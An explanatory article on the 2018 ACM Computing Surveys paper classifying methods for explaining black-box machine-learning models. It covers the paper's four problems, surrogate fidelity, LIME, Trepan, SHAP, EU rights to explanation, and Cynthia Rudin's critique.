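# The 2018 survey of methods for explaining black-box models and Fosca Giannotti's ERC XAI project

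## The 2018 survey and the ideas it starts from

Explainable artificial intelligence is the field of computer science that tries to give people understandable reasons for a machine-learning model's decisions. Such a model learns from past examples to turn a description of a case, such as a loan applicant's income and debts, into a decision. Many of the most accurate models use so many intermediate calculations that nobody can follow how they reach a decision. By 2018 researchers had proposed many ways of explaining these models. *A Survey of Methods for Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) sorted these methods by the problem each one solves. The 42-page article, published in the journal ACM Computing Surveys, became one of the most cited papers in the field. Fosca Giannotti, one of its six authors, later took up some of its open questions in XAI, a project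 she led with a grant from the European Research Council.

Six members of the KDD Lab in Pisa wrote the survey. The lab is a data-mining group that the University of Pisa shares with ISTI-CNR, a computer science institute of Italy's National Research Council. Riccardo Guidotti, Anna Monreale, Salvatore Ruggieri, Franco Turini and Dino Pedreschi listed the university as their affiliation, and Fosca Giannotti listed the institute. They posted a preprint in February 2018, and the journal accepted a revised version in June and published it in August. SoBigData, a research-infrastructure project under the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme, funded the work.

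Three of the survey's six authors, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, had worked on discrimination before they worked on explanation. In 2008 they published an early paper on how data mining can pick up unfair treatment from historical records and repeat it, even when the data has no column for ethnicity or sex. The survey opens with the same concern. A model that learns from past human decisions can absorb the prejudices in them, and if nobody can interpret the model, people may mistake those prejudices for general rules.

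Guidotti and colleagues found "many ad hoc scattered results" in the existing research but no systematic classification. Each paper addressed one specific problem and used its own definition, stated or implied, of "interpretable" and "explanation". Machine-learning researchers mostly wanted to describe how black boxes work, while data miners were more interested in explaining decisions, even without understanding the mechanism. Two papers could therefore both present ways to explain a model, with results that nobody could compare. The survey formally defined four problems and classified each method under one of them.

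### The cases that motivated it

COMPAS is a score that American courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The company Northpointe sold it and kept its workings secret. Journalists at ProPublica compared the scores with what defendants went on to do. In Guidotti and colleagues' summary of the result, COMPAS classed black people who did not reoffend as high risk twice as often as white people who did not, and classed white repeat offenders as low risk twice as often as black ones. Northpointe disputed the charge of bias, arguing that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. ProPublica found the disparity without opening the model, but outsiders could not work out which inputs produced it.

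*A Survey of Methods for Explaining Black Box Models* acknowledges that discrimination does not require an opaque model. It cites a program that St George's Hospital Medical School in London used to screen applicants in the 1970s and 1980s. The program had no information on ethnicity, but it lowered the chances of women and ethnic minorities based on surnames and places of birth.

In the second case, which involves no secrecy, a classifier meant to tell wolves from huskies labelled an animal a wolf solely because there was snow in the background. A good test score would not reveal this if the test wolves also stood in snow. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who built the classifier in 2016, deliberately picked training photographs with snow behind the wolves and none behind the huskies, to see whether people would notice the flaw once they saw an explanation. The survey is therefore not quite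 right to list the case as an accidental artefact of the training data. The experiment is decent evidence that explanations can expose such a flaw, but much weaker evidence of how often such flaws arise on their own.

Besides the wolf example, the survey includes an older story about tanks. An army trains a classifier to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones. It does well on the test set but badly in the field, and someone eventually notices that the friendly tanks were all in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud. In the February preprint, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) presented this story as fact. In the published version, they added that it is unclear whether the story is real or hypothetical, a doubt they took from their source paper. They also made the story more prominent by adding a pair of pictures to illustrate it.

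### What counts as an explanation

Guidotti and colleagues define a black box as a model whose internals are either unknown to the observer or "known but uninterpretable by humans". COMPAS is the first kind, because outsiders could not see the model, though it may have been simple. A large neural network is the second kind, even to engineers who have access to all its parameters. Disclosing a model's internals would therefore help only with the first kind.

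"A Survey of Methods for Explaining Black Box Models" defines interpretability as the ability to explain something or give its meaning in terms a human can understand. It notes that this definition implicitly assumes the terms themselves need no further explanation. That assumption may fail when a lender tells a loan applicant that her "revolving utilisation" was too high, because she may not know what the term means.

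An explanation is an "interface" between people and a decision maker. It must be an accurate proxy for the decision maker, and people must be able to understand it. Most of the difficulty in the field comes from trying to meet both conditions, since either is easy to meet alone. A printout of every weight in a neural network is completely accurate but useless to nearly everyone. People can easily understand "The bank refused you because of your finances", but that might have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

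Interpretability can be global or local. A model is globally interpretable if a person can understand its whole logic and follow the reasoning to every possible outcome. It is locally interpretable if a person can understand only the reasons for one decision. A bank's regulator would probably want global interpretability, while a rejected applicant has more use for the reasons behind their own rejection.

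In the survey, interpretability also depends on who needs the explanation and how much time they have. Someone responding to an imminent disaster needs a simple explanation, a loan officer can take time over a fuller one, and a domain expert may prefer a larger, more sophisticated model to a small one. These points are sensible but have had little testing. In the preprint, Guidotti and colleagues wrote that no one had run real experiments on how long people need to understand an explanation; the published version cites two. Some decisions need no explanation, so a black box is adequate for detecting a cat in a picture if nothing important depends on the result.

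Which models meet the standard? Guidotti and colleagues report that the literature recognises three types:

- **Decision trees** put a series of tests to a case, such as whether income is below some threshold, and each answer leads down a branch until the case reaches a leaf that carries the decision. The path from the root to the leaf reads as an if-then rule.
- **Rules** state such conditions directly. Unlike the leaves of a tree, two rules can match the same case and give opposite answers, so a system of rules needs some way of settling conflicts. A common one is to put the rules in order and let the first match win, but then nobody can read a rule without also reading the ones above it.
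- **Linear models** add up weighted features. The sign of each contribution shows which way a feature pushed the result, and its size shows how hard.

This list reflects a consensus among researchers more than a finding about readers, and the survey considers the three types interpretable only at "human-reasonable sizes". A tree with thousands of leaves may capture the logic of a black box perfectly and still be too large for anyone to understand, and so may a linear model with a great many features. Researchers therefore measure complexity by the depth of a tree, the number of non-zero weights in a linear model, or the number of conditions in a rule. The survey calls these measures rough approximations, and notes that whether a tree is more complex than an equivalent set of rules can depend heavily on the person reading them. Images and texts also reach a model as long vectors of numbers,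 so researchers cannot simply use a tree or a rule for them as they might for a table of loan applicants.

### Accuracy and fidelity

One common way to explain a black box is to build a surrogate, an interpretable model that imitates it. The survey uses *b* for the black box and *c* for the interpretable predictor, and it scores *c* on accuracy and fidelity. Accuracy is the share of test cases on which *c* gives the true answer. Fidelity is the share on which *c* gives the same answer as *b*, whether or not that answer is true. Fidelity can therefore be measured without knowing the true answers, as long as the black box's outputs are visible.

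A surrogate can copy an accurate black box faithfully and still differ from it in accuracy. Suppose, as an invented example, that a black box predicts whether each of 1,000 loan applicants will repay or default, and is right about 900 of them. A surrogate that agrees with it on 850 applicants has a fidelity of 85%, but its accuracy could be as low as 75% or as high as 95%. It is 75% if all 150 disagreements are on applicants the black box got right, and 95% if the disagreements include all 100 applicants it got wrong.

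Everything depends on where the 150 disagreements fall. With only two answers available, a surrogate that departs from a correct black box must be wrong, and one that departs from a mistaken black box must be right. Let *k* be the number of disagreements that fall among the black box's 100 mistakes. The surrogate gains those *k* cases and loses the other 150 − *k*, so the number it gets right is

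900 − (150 − *k*) + *k* = 750 + 2*k*.

Since the black box made 100 mistakes, *k* can be anything from 0 to 100. The surrogate is right on 750 cases (75%) if *k* is 0 and on 950 (95%) if *k* is 100, which is more accurate than the black box. If the disagreements were spread evenly over the applicants, *k* would be 15 and the surrogate's accuracy would be 78%.

The two extremes have the same fidelity but would serve different purposes. The 95% surrogate is the better predictor, and a bank might do well to replace the black box with it. But it can't explain the black box's mistakes, because it disagrees with the black box on every one of them. The 75% surrogate reproduces all 100 mistakes, so an investigator would learn more from it about why the black box wrongly turned people away. Even then, fidelity measures only how often the two models give the same answers. If every wolf in the test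 set stands in snow, a surrogate that relies on ear shape could match the snow classifier on every photograph and still give the wrong reason for its answers.

### The right to an explanation

The survey came out three months after the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, began to apply. Guidotti and colleagues read the regulation as introducing, "to some extent", a right to an explanation of automated decisions, and warned that this right would remain a "dead letter" without technology to explain the logic of black boxes. They acknowledged that legal scholars disagreed about the right's scope. The survey slightly misquotes the law as requiring "meaningful explanations of the logic involved", rather than "meaningful information about the logic involved", and much of the legal dispute was about the difference between the two.

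Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, whom the survey cites, argued in 2017 that the GDPR contained no right to have an individual decision explained. They read the binding articles as requiring only information about how a system works in general. The reference to an explanation of the decision was in a recital, a part of the preamble with no binding force of its own. The wording gave this view some support. The legal analysis *Right to explanation* notes that the phrase used for the required information also appears in the articles on what a company must tell people beforehand, when there is no decision yet to explain. If the phrase means the same thing everywhere, an abstract description of the system would be enough.

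The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected that position on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. A second court, which had to enforce that ruling, could not tell what the company had to do, so it asked the CJEU.

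They answered that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way that lets the customer understand which of her data it used and how. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. In a passage quoted in Ropes & Gray's *Computer says no*, they add that a detailed description of every step is not enough either. A company that claims trade secrets must give the material to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

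The judgment comes close to the survey's two conditions for an explanation, that it be an accurate proxy for the decision-maker and comprehensible to people. A complete formula fails because the customer cannot understand it. The word "actually" also rules out a clear explanation that misdescribes how the score was produced. The law firm CMS and the consumer lobby BEUC, in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), both read the judgment as recognising a "genuine right" to an explanation. That right covers only decisions that are fully automated and significantly affect a person.

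The case does not fit the "dead letter" warning well. The dispute was about disclosure and trade secrets, and the press release mentions no difficulty in understanding the model. Dun & Bradstreet's score was a black box in the survey's first sense, because its workings were hidden, and a court order can deal with that. The warning applies more strongly to the second kind, models that people cannot understand even when their workings are visible. A company that cannot work out how its own model used a customer's data cannot honestly comply, so for such models the right does depend on the methods the survey collected.

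The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, adds another right. Under the current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The system must be on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes employment and access to essential services. The decision must also significantly affect the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article covers decisions made "on the basis of" a system's output, so a decision can still qualify if a human signs it. But the article applies only where no other EU law already provides the right, and after the Dun & Bradstreet judgment the GDPR provides much of it.

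It is unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 yet. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the so-called Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force. It postponed the rules that classify the listed systems as high-risk, along with the duties attached to them, to 2 December 2027, but did not amend Article 86. Read literally, the right has applied since August 2026 to a class of systems whose defining rules do not apply until December 2027.

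Two national courts have already asked the CJEU about Article 86. In one case, from Sofia, a telecoms company is suing a consumer over unpaid bills, and the consumer argues that the company's automatic calculation of fees falls under the article, according to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025). Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, judged in May 2026 that neither case could succeed on that basis yet. The package that contained the Omnibus also proposes amendments to the GDPR. Parliament and the Council were still negotiating these after the Omnibus became law, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

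## The four explanation problems

Anyone who wants to understand how a lender decides can study the model the lender already uses, or build a new one that people can read from the start. Guidotti and colleagues make this the main division in their taxonomy, and they split the study of an existing model into three problems:

- Black box explanation: start from an existing model.
  - Model explanation: account for its whole logic.
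  - Outcome explanation: give the reasons for one decision.
  - Model inspection: show some property of the model, such as how it responds to one input.
- Transparent box design: learn an interpretable model directly from training data.

*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) describes a loan applicant who is 22, has no job and no car, and asks for 10k. The lender's model rejects the application. Each of the four problems leads to a different way of understanding that rejection.

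### A tree that imitates the whole model

In the survey's notation, a black box *b* takes the description of a case, *x*, and returns a decision, *b*(*x*). *X* is a set of such cases. Definition 4.1 states the model explanation problem: given *b* and *X*, find an explanation *E* by way of an interpretable global predictor *c_g*, where

c_g = f(b, X) and E = ε_g(c_g, X).

The function *f* is any procedure that builds the surrogate from the black box and the cases. The "explanation logic" *ε_g* turns the surrogate into something to show a person. If the surrogate is a small decision tree, *ε_g* may leave it unchanged, because the tree is already the explanation. For a reader with less time, *ε_g* could condense the tree into a list of the most important features. The explanation *E* must belong to a "human-interpretable domain", such as the set of decision trees. The set of cases *X* can be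 anything from an empty set to the black box's training data, and *f* may add invented cases, using *b* to label them.

For the lender, *E* could be a decision tree that gives the same answer as the model for nearly every applicant. The 22-year-old's path might go through "aged 25 or under", then "no job", then "request above 5k", and end in a refusal. Other applicants would follow other branches, and a regulator could read every branch.

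In 1996, Craven and Shavlik solved this problem for neural networks with an algorithm called Trepan, described in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. It labels the training cases with the network's answers instead of the true ones and grows a decision tree on them. Ordinary tree-growing algorithms run short of cases near the bottom of the tree because every test divides the data further. Trepan makes up new cases that fit the branch and gets their labels from the network, so in the experiments it always had at least 1,000 cases when choosing a test.

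Trepan also scores each node to decide which to extend next, multiplying the share of cases that reach the node by the share of those on which the tree disagrees with the network. A node that receives 40% of cases and agrees with the network on 90% of them scores 0.04. A node that receives 10% of cases and disagrees on half of them scores 0.05, so Trepan extends it first. Trepan stops when every leaf almost certainly contains a single class, or when the tree reaches a size limit.

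On four data sets, the trees' predictions matched those of their networks on 86% to 96% of test cases. The trees were less accurate than the networks but more accurate than trees that standard algorithms learned from the data alone. On heart disease, for example, the network scored 84.5%, Trepan's tree 81.8% and the standard C4.5 algorithm 71.0%. Craven and Shavlik also argued that the trees were comprehensible, but they based this on the number of nodes and symbols and did not test whether anyone could follow the trees.

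### The reasons for one refusal

The applicant probably cares little about the branches that apply to other people. Definition 4.2 covers the outcome explanation problem: given *b* and a single case *x*, find an explanation *e* by way of an interpretable local predictor *c_l*, where

c_l = f(b, x) and e = ε_l(c_l, x).

The local surrogate *c_l* only has to be useful around *x*. It could be a small tree built from applicants who resemble the 22-year-old, and *ε_l* could then pick out the path he follows. In the loan example, that path gives the rule "if age is 25 or under, there is no job and the amount is above 5k, refuse", which doesn't use the fact that he has no car.

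LIME, the best-known method for this problem, takes a different route. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, make many altered copies of a case, for instance by deleting some of the words in a text, and run each copy through the black box. They weight the copies by their closeness to the original, then fit a linear model with only a few features to the black box's answers. In the survey's letters, LIME looks for the *c_l* that minimises

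L(b, c_l, π_x) + Ω(c_l).

*L* measures how badly the surrogate matches the black box near *x*, and *Ω* penalises complexity. The weight *π_x* falls quickly with distance from *x*, at a rate that depends on a width *σ* set by the user. A copy at distance *σ* has a weight of about 0.37, and a copy at twice that distance has about 0.02.

As implemented, LIME returns feature weights, not a rule. The applicant might learn that having no job counted heavily towards the refusal and his age somewhat less, but not that the threshold was 5k. Weights can still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME showed that for one post the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with either subject.

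### A plot of refusals against age

A lender's compliance officer might want to know only whether the model treats young people harshly. Definition 4.3, the model inspection problem, asks for a representation *r* of some property of the black box:

r = f(b, X).

Model inspection uses no surrogate and no explanation logic. It provides a visual or textual representation, which doesn't have to give a global understanding of the model.

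The partial dependence plot is a standard choice that goes back to Friedman's *Greedy function approximation* (2001). To plot refusals against age, an analyst sets every applicant's age to 20, leaves their other details unchanged, and records the share that the model refuses. Repeating this for 21, 22 and so on produces a curve. Analysts usually plot one to three features, according to *pdp*, an article about an R package that draws these plots.

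The curve is an average, so it can hide opposite effects that cancel out. Suppose half of all applicants have jobs, and the model refuses jobless people under 40 and employed people aged 40 or over. The refusal rate is then 50% at every age and the plot is a flat line, even though turning 40 reverses the decision for every applicant. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013), Goldstein and colleagues addressed this problem by drawing one curve per case, a method they called individual conditional expectation, or ICE. The 22-year-old's curve would drop from refusal to acceptance at 40.

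### A lender model made of rules

The lender could instead use a model that people can understand. Definition 4.4, the transparent box design problem, covers this case and involves no black box *b*. Given training data *D* = {*X*, *Ŷ*}, where *Ŷ* holds the known answers, the task is to learn an interpretable predictor *c*. If *c* is locally interpretable, *ε_l*(*c*, *x*) explains a single decision. If it is globally interpretable, *ε_g*(*c*, *X*) explains the model.

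*Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis* (Letham, Rudin and colleagues, 2015) describes one such method, Bayesian Rule Lists. The method first searches the data for simple conditions that apply to enough people. It sets a prior probability that favours short lists of short conditions, then repeatedly adds, removes and reorders conditions to find lists that also fit the data well. The result is an ordered series of if-then statements, each with a probability. For the lender, the first line might give a high probability of default to applicants of 25 or under who have no job and want more than 5k.

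The method's best evidence comes from the records of 12,586 patients with an irregular heartbeat. Letham and colleagues used these records to produce a rule list that predicted strokes more accurately than CHADS2, a points score that doctors were already using. They judged the list to be just as interpretable as CHADS2.

Even a short list is easy to misread, though. Their list for survival on the *Titanic* begins with adult men, who have a 21% chance, and then gives third-class passengers 44%. The 44% applies only to third-class women and children, since the first line already covers the men, but the paper illustrates the second line by saying that a passenger is likely to die because he or she was in third class.

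Fidelity does not apply to this problem, because *c* is not meant to imitate another model. For the same reason, a new rule list cannot explain why the old model rejected the 22-year-old, and the new list might well have accepted him.

### Querying a model and opening it up

Trepan, LIME and partial dependence plots all query the model and use only its answers, without looking inside it. The survey calls such methods "generalizable", and an older literature on rule extraction calls them "pedagogical". Other methods, which that literature calls "decompositional", use the model's internals. For example, one method in the survey measures how much the trees in a random forest differ from one another, groups similar trees and presents a typical tree from each group. It would not work on a neural network, which has no trees to compare.

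A method's label can therefore be narrower than its real scope. Craven and Shavlik presented Trepan as a way of explaining neural networks, but it needs only the network's answers. They pointed out that it could also work on other opaque systems, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, which decide a case by looking at the most similar past ones. Guidotti and colleagues make the same point about three later methods that build trees from neural networks. G-REX, a rule-extraction method, was first used on neural networks, but its developers later applied it to tree ensembles as well.

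An outsider who can submit applications to the lender's model can run a query-only method on it even if the lender keeps the model secret, but a method that needs the model's internals requires the lender's cooperation. The survey mostly assumes that users can query the model freely. It sets aside the case in which they have only a fixed file of past decisions, because research on that case was lacking.

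Looking inside a model can have advantages over only querying it. The survey describes a method by Fung and colleagues that converts a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary, into rules that are asymptotically equivalent to it. No finite number of queries can guarantee this for an arbitrary model, because the model may behave differently on untested cases. The cases invented for queries can also be unrealistic. Trepan draws each feature from its own distribution, subject to the tests on the branch, so it may produce a 22-year-old with thirty years of work experience. The tree then uses some of its limited size to imitate the network's behavior on such cases.

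### Methods that fit more than one problem

The methods in the survey don't always fit these definitions neatly. Guidotti and colleagues describe inspection as "somehow in the middle" between explaining a model and explaining an outcome, depending on each paper's motivation. The clearest difference they give is that model explanation, unlike inspection, requires an interpretable global predictor. A person could therefore work out the decision on a new applicant from the lender's tree, but not from the age plot.

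TreeView fails that test because the survey classifies it as an inspection method but describes its output as a surrogate decision tree that approximates a neural network, which is what Definition 4.1 requires. The survey also classifies ICE plots as inspection, but *VINE* (2019), a paper on a related plotting tool, suggests that ICE could perhaps be called a local method because it draws a curve for each case.

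For images, the survey classes saliency masks as outcome explanation and activation maximization as inspection. A saliency mask marks the part of a picture that was mainly responsible for a decision. Activation maximization searches for an input that makes a chosen part of a neural network respond as strongly as possible. For the wolf classifier that relies on snow, a mask would highlight the snow in one photograph, while activation maximization might generate a new image of a snowfield. But researchers also use activation maximization to find the pixels behind a particular decision, and the survey describes a "very soft difference" between the two groups. Its tables list two methods under both problems, including VisualBackProp, a debugging tool for self-driving cars.

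Saliency masks do not fit Definition 4.2 well. The definition requires the explanation to come from an interpretable predictor, and the survey treats the mask as that predictor. But a mask cannot take a new picture and return a decision, so it is not a predictor. On a strict reading, Definition 4.3 fits better, since a mask is a visual representation of a property of one prediction.

Three other placements are harder to defend:

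- Generalized additive models score a case by adding up a separate curve for each feature, so the lender's model would be a curve for age plus a curve for amount and so on. People can read these curves directly. The survey nevertheless lists the models under model explanation, as a way of interpreting other models. That would be right if someone fitted the curves to a black box's answers. But the survey's own example is a hospital study that used such a model to predict pneumonia risk, which looks like transparent box design.
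- Lei and colleagues built a text classifier that learns to pick out a short "rationale", a few words that must be enough for the prediction by themselves. The survey files this under outcome explanation, although by its own account the rationales are part of the model's training. Definition 4.4 explicitly allows for a predictor that is only locally interpretable, and this seems to be one.
- Tolomei and colleagues use the internals of a random forest to recommend changes that would turn a negative decision into a positive one. Such advice to the 22-year-old might be to ask for less money. It concerns one person's decision, but the survey files the method under model explanation, on the grounds that it also shows how helpful each feature is for such changes. LORE, the authors' own method, also tells people what would reverse a decision, and the survey puts it under outcome explanation.

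Most of these conflicts arise because the survey assigns each paper to one main category, while a technique can serve several purposes. For example, the same additive model is a surrogate when trained on a black box's predictions and a transparent model when trained on the true labels. The four definitions are therefore better suited to describing tasks than to classifying algorithms.

### What the journal version changed

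The February 2018 preprint had different definitions. In it, Guidotti and colleagues defined model explanation as finding a function that takes a black box and a labelled dataset and returns a global predictor "able to mimic the behavior of *b*". They used the same phrase to define outcome explanation, but removed it from both definitions in the published version.

Other changes were improvements. The preprint built the local predictor from a whole dataset, while the published version builds it from the case that needs explaining. The formal definition of inspection now includes textual output, which the preprint had mentioned only when introducing the problem. The preprint also defined *b* as an uninterpretable model, which would exclude a simple formula that a company keeps secret. Two methods moved out of transparent box design. One used game theory to explain individual predictions of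 any black box, so it was an odd fit there, and it moved to outcome explanation. The other, which reconstructs images from a network's internal representations, moved to inspection.

The new wording closely resembles the definitions in *Local Rule-Based Explanations*, which the same authors posted in May, a month before the journal accepted the revised survey. They probably carried the wording over from that paper.

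Without the phrase about mimicry, nothing in the definitions seems to rule out an unfaithful explanation. Suppose the lender's model refuses 70% of applicants. A procedure that finds the model's most common answer and returns the one-line tree "refuse everyone" satisfies Definition 4.1, because it derives from *b* and *X* a global predictor that anybody can understand. Definition 4.2 would likewise accept "refused because he has no car" even if the model ignores cars.

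The surrounding text excludes these answers. Just before Definition 4.1, Guidotti and colleagues write that the surrogate should be able to mimic the black box. They don't repeat this requirement around Definition 4.2, where only their general remark that an explanation must be an accurate proxy for the decision maker applies. They also define fidelity but set no minimum for it, and they measure it over a whole test set, which is the wrong test for a surrogate that only has to match the black box near one applicant.

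The preprint's phrase, "able to mimic", would not have solved this, because it also sets no threshold and is not limited to cases near *x*. Taken literally, it would have disqualified LIME, whose linear model may be badly wrong about distant cases. A better definition would specify a neighbourhood around the case and a minimum rate of agreement within it. LIME partly does this, because its formula penalises disagreement near *x*. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if a model is highly non-linear even locally, and they suggest showing users an estimate of each explanation's faithfulness.

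The "human-interpretable domain" is a bigger gap, because the survey never defines it. Its examples are decision trees and sets of rules, but a decision tree can be too large for anyone to follow. In *Local Rule-Based Explanations*, Guidotti and colleagues raise the question of which domain is comprehensible and answer it by specifying the format of their own method's output, on the assumption that users can follow elementary logical rules. LIME's complexity penalty limits the size of an explanation by capping its number of features, but somebody has to choose the cap. Ribeiro and colleagues used a constant and left other choices to future work.

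## How the survey sorted existing methods, and how others have used and disputed it

Guidotti and colleagues recorded four features of each method: the problem it solves, the form its explanations take (which they call the "explanator"), the type of black box it can explain, and the type of data that black box takes. Their eight explanators are decision trees, rules, feature importance, saliency masks, partial dependence plots, activation maximization, sensitivity analysis and prototypes. Sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's output changes when its inputs change. A prototype is a typical example, such as a clearly written zero used to explain why a model classified a scrawled digit as a zero.

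This list mixes kinds of explanation with ways of producing one. The survey files Quantitative Input Influence, a method from 2016, under sensitivity analysis, although it gives the user a set of feature importances. The subdivision of black boxes is tidier. It consists of neural networks, deep neural networks, tree ensembles, support vector machines and other non-linear models, with the label "agnostic" for methods that work on any model.

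The survey has one table for each of the four problems. Counting their rows by data type, and picking out the methods built for deep neural networks, gives these totals:

| Problem | Entries | Tabular data | Images | Text | Any data | Built for deep networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model explanation | 25 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Outcome explanation | 22 | 6 | 11 | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| Model inspection | 20 | 11 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
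| Transparent box design | 10 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | not applicable |
| Total | 77 | 49 | 18 | 2 | 8 | 23 |

The 77 entries cover 74 distinct methods, because three appear twice. MFI, which measures feature importance, is listed under both model explanation and outcome explanation. VisualBackProp and a method by Zintgraf and colleagues are listed under both outcome explanation and inspection.

### What the tables show

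Global surrogates were almost entirely a technique for tabular data. Of the 25 entries for model explanation, 24 work only on tables. The exception is PALM, which uses a decision tree to divide the training data into groups and then fits a separate model to each group. Saliency masks were just as closely tied to images, with 13 of 14 entries. (It should perhaps be 12. The table lists a method for brain recordings under images, while the text says that such recordings count roughly as tabular data.)

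This split makes sense because a tree can usefully test an applicant's income, but testing whether the 3,041st pixel is darker than 0.4 would not help anyone understand a decision. A mask instead highlights part of the picture and leaves the viewer to recognise what is there.

No method in the model explanation table was built specifically for deep neural networks, the models causing most of the concern by 2018. Of the table's 25 methods, 14 date from before 2010, compared with one of the 22 for outcome explanation. As models grew, researchers largely turned from explaining whole models to explaining single decisions. Guidotti and colleagues wrote that this local approach was becoming the most studied.

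These counts cover only the papers the authors collected, which may not represent the field. The survey gives no database, search terms or rules for including a paper, so readers can't repeat the search or tell what it missed. The six authors are data miners and may well have found more work on tabular data than vision researchers would have. A different search would probably show the same large contrasts, but differences of two or three entries mean little.

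The survey deals almost exclusively with classification, where a model picks one of several labels. Its formal definition of a predictor also allows numerical outputs, but few of the methods it describes explain models that produce them. For systems that rank options, such as recommender systems, it refers readers to another survey.

### Two omissions

Two papers from 2017 are missing from the survey's 143 references, and both became central to the field.

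Lundberg and Lee's SHAP explains a prediction by crediting each feature with its average contribution over every order in which the features could be added. Suppose a lender's model refuses 30% of applicants on average. For one applicant, the chance of refusal rises to 60% if the model is given only the fact that he has no job, to 40% if it is given only his age, and to 90% if it is given both. Joblessness adds 30 points if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, so SHAP credits it with the average, 40. Age adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so it is credited with 20. Together they account for the whole rise of 60 points. SHAP and LIME are now the standard baselines for new methods.

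Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations, which tell a person what small change to their case would have reversed the decision, such as asking for 4k instead of 10k. Counterfactuals have since become a research area of their own. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) put them in a separate class and listed SHAP first among the methods for tabular data. Three of its six authors, Giannotti, Guidotti and Pedreschi, also co-wrote the 2018 survey.

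The survey did include methods related to both ideas. It covers a 2010 method by Štrumbelj and Kononenko that uses the same game theory as SHAP, and LORE, the authors' own method, produces counterfactual rules. But leaving out SHAP weakened the classification. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods, including LIME, layer-wise relevance propagation and Quantitative Input Influence, all produce explanations of the same mathematical form, a sum with one term per feature. The survey puts LIME under feature importance, relevance propagation under saliency masks, and Quantitative Input Influence under model inspection, so its tables don't show how closely the three are related.

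### Who cites it, and for what

*Science and technology for the explanation of AI decision making*, the final CORDIS report on Giannotti's project, covers the period to September 2025. It reports more than 7,000 citations for the survey (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) but does not name a database. Scopus, which lists mostly peer-reviewed publications, showed 3,991 in April 2026. The higher figure probably comes from a broader index that includes preprints and theses.

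For comparison, Scopus showed 210 citations in June 2026 for *Benchmarking and survey of explanation methods for black box models* (2023), the journal version of the paper by Bodria and colleagues. The 2018 survey has had much longer to collect citations, but it has also averaged six to nine times as many per year, surely partly because it came early. A citation count also doesn't show whether a paper uses the survey's four problems or cites it only to support the general claim that many models are black boxes.

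In *Explaining Explanations*, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) set out the scheme's four features and four problems and called it "a meaningful contribution". They also wrote that most of the methods in it apply to neural networks. In the published tables, this is true only if one counts the 20 entries that work on any model. Without them, the figure is 33 of the 67 entries that explain an existing model, or just under half.

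Gilpin and colleagues then chose a coarser division, into three groups:

- Explanations of processing account for why an input led to an output. This group includes surrogate models, rule extraction and saliency maps.
- Explanations of representation describe what information a network holds in its layers, its individual neurons or combinations of neurons.
- Explanation-producing systems are networks designed to be easier to explain, including some that write out a reason for each answer.

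Gilpin and colleagues wanted to group methods that people could evaluate in the same way. Researchers can check a surrogate against the model it imitates, while they might test a neuron's role by measuring how well it detects some concept, such as a texture. This grouping removes some of the survey's awkward boundaries. The survey puts Integrated Gradients, which attributes a network's prediction to its inputs, under inspection and the similar DeepLIFT under outcome explanation. Gilpin and colleagues put both under saliency mapping. But they also group LIME's local models with whole-model decision trees, so their scheme is less useful to a rejected applicant who wants to know which methods explain a single refusal.

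Other authors mainly reused the survey's definitions. Bodria and colleagues repeat its description of an explanation as an "interface". A 2025/26 course at the University of Pisa still uses the survey's definition of a black box, word for word, in its slides. The examples on the slide are deep networks, support vector machines and ensembles, so students could easily miss that a simple but secret formula also counts as a black box.

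### Rudin's objection

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that much of this research addresses the wrong problem. She had helped develop at least three of the ten transparent methods in the survey, including Bayesian Rule Lists.

Rudin's central argument is that a surrogate perfectly faithful to a black box could replace it, and that any other surrogate is wrong about some cases. A person who receives an explanation cannot tell whether theirs is one of those cases. Even a faithful explanation may give too little information. Rudin showed saliency maps of one photograph for the labels "Siberian husky" and "flute", and the two maps looked almost the same. They showed which parts of the photograph the network used, but not how it used them.

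Rudin also rejected the assumption that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least for tabular data with meaningful features. One of her examples, a short list of rules that uses only age, sex and prior offences, predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS. She proposed that nobody should deploy a black box for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable model performs equally well.

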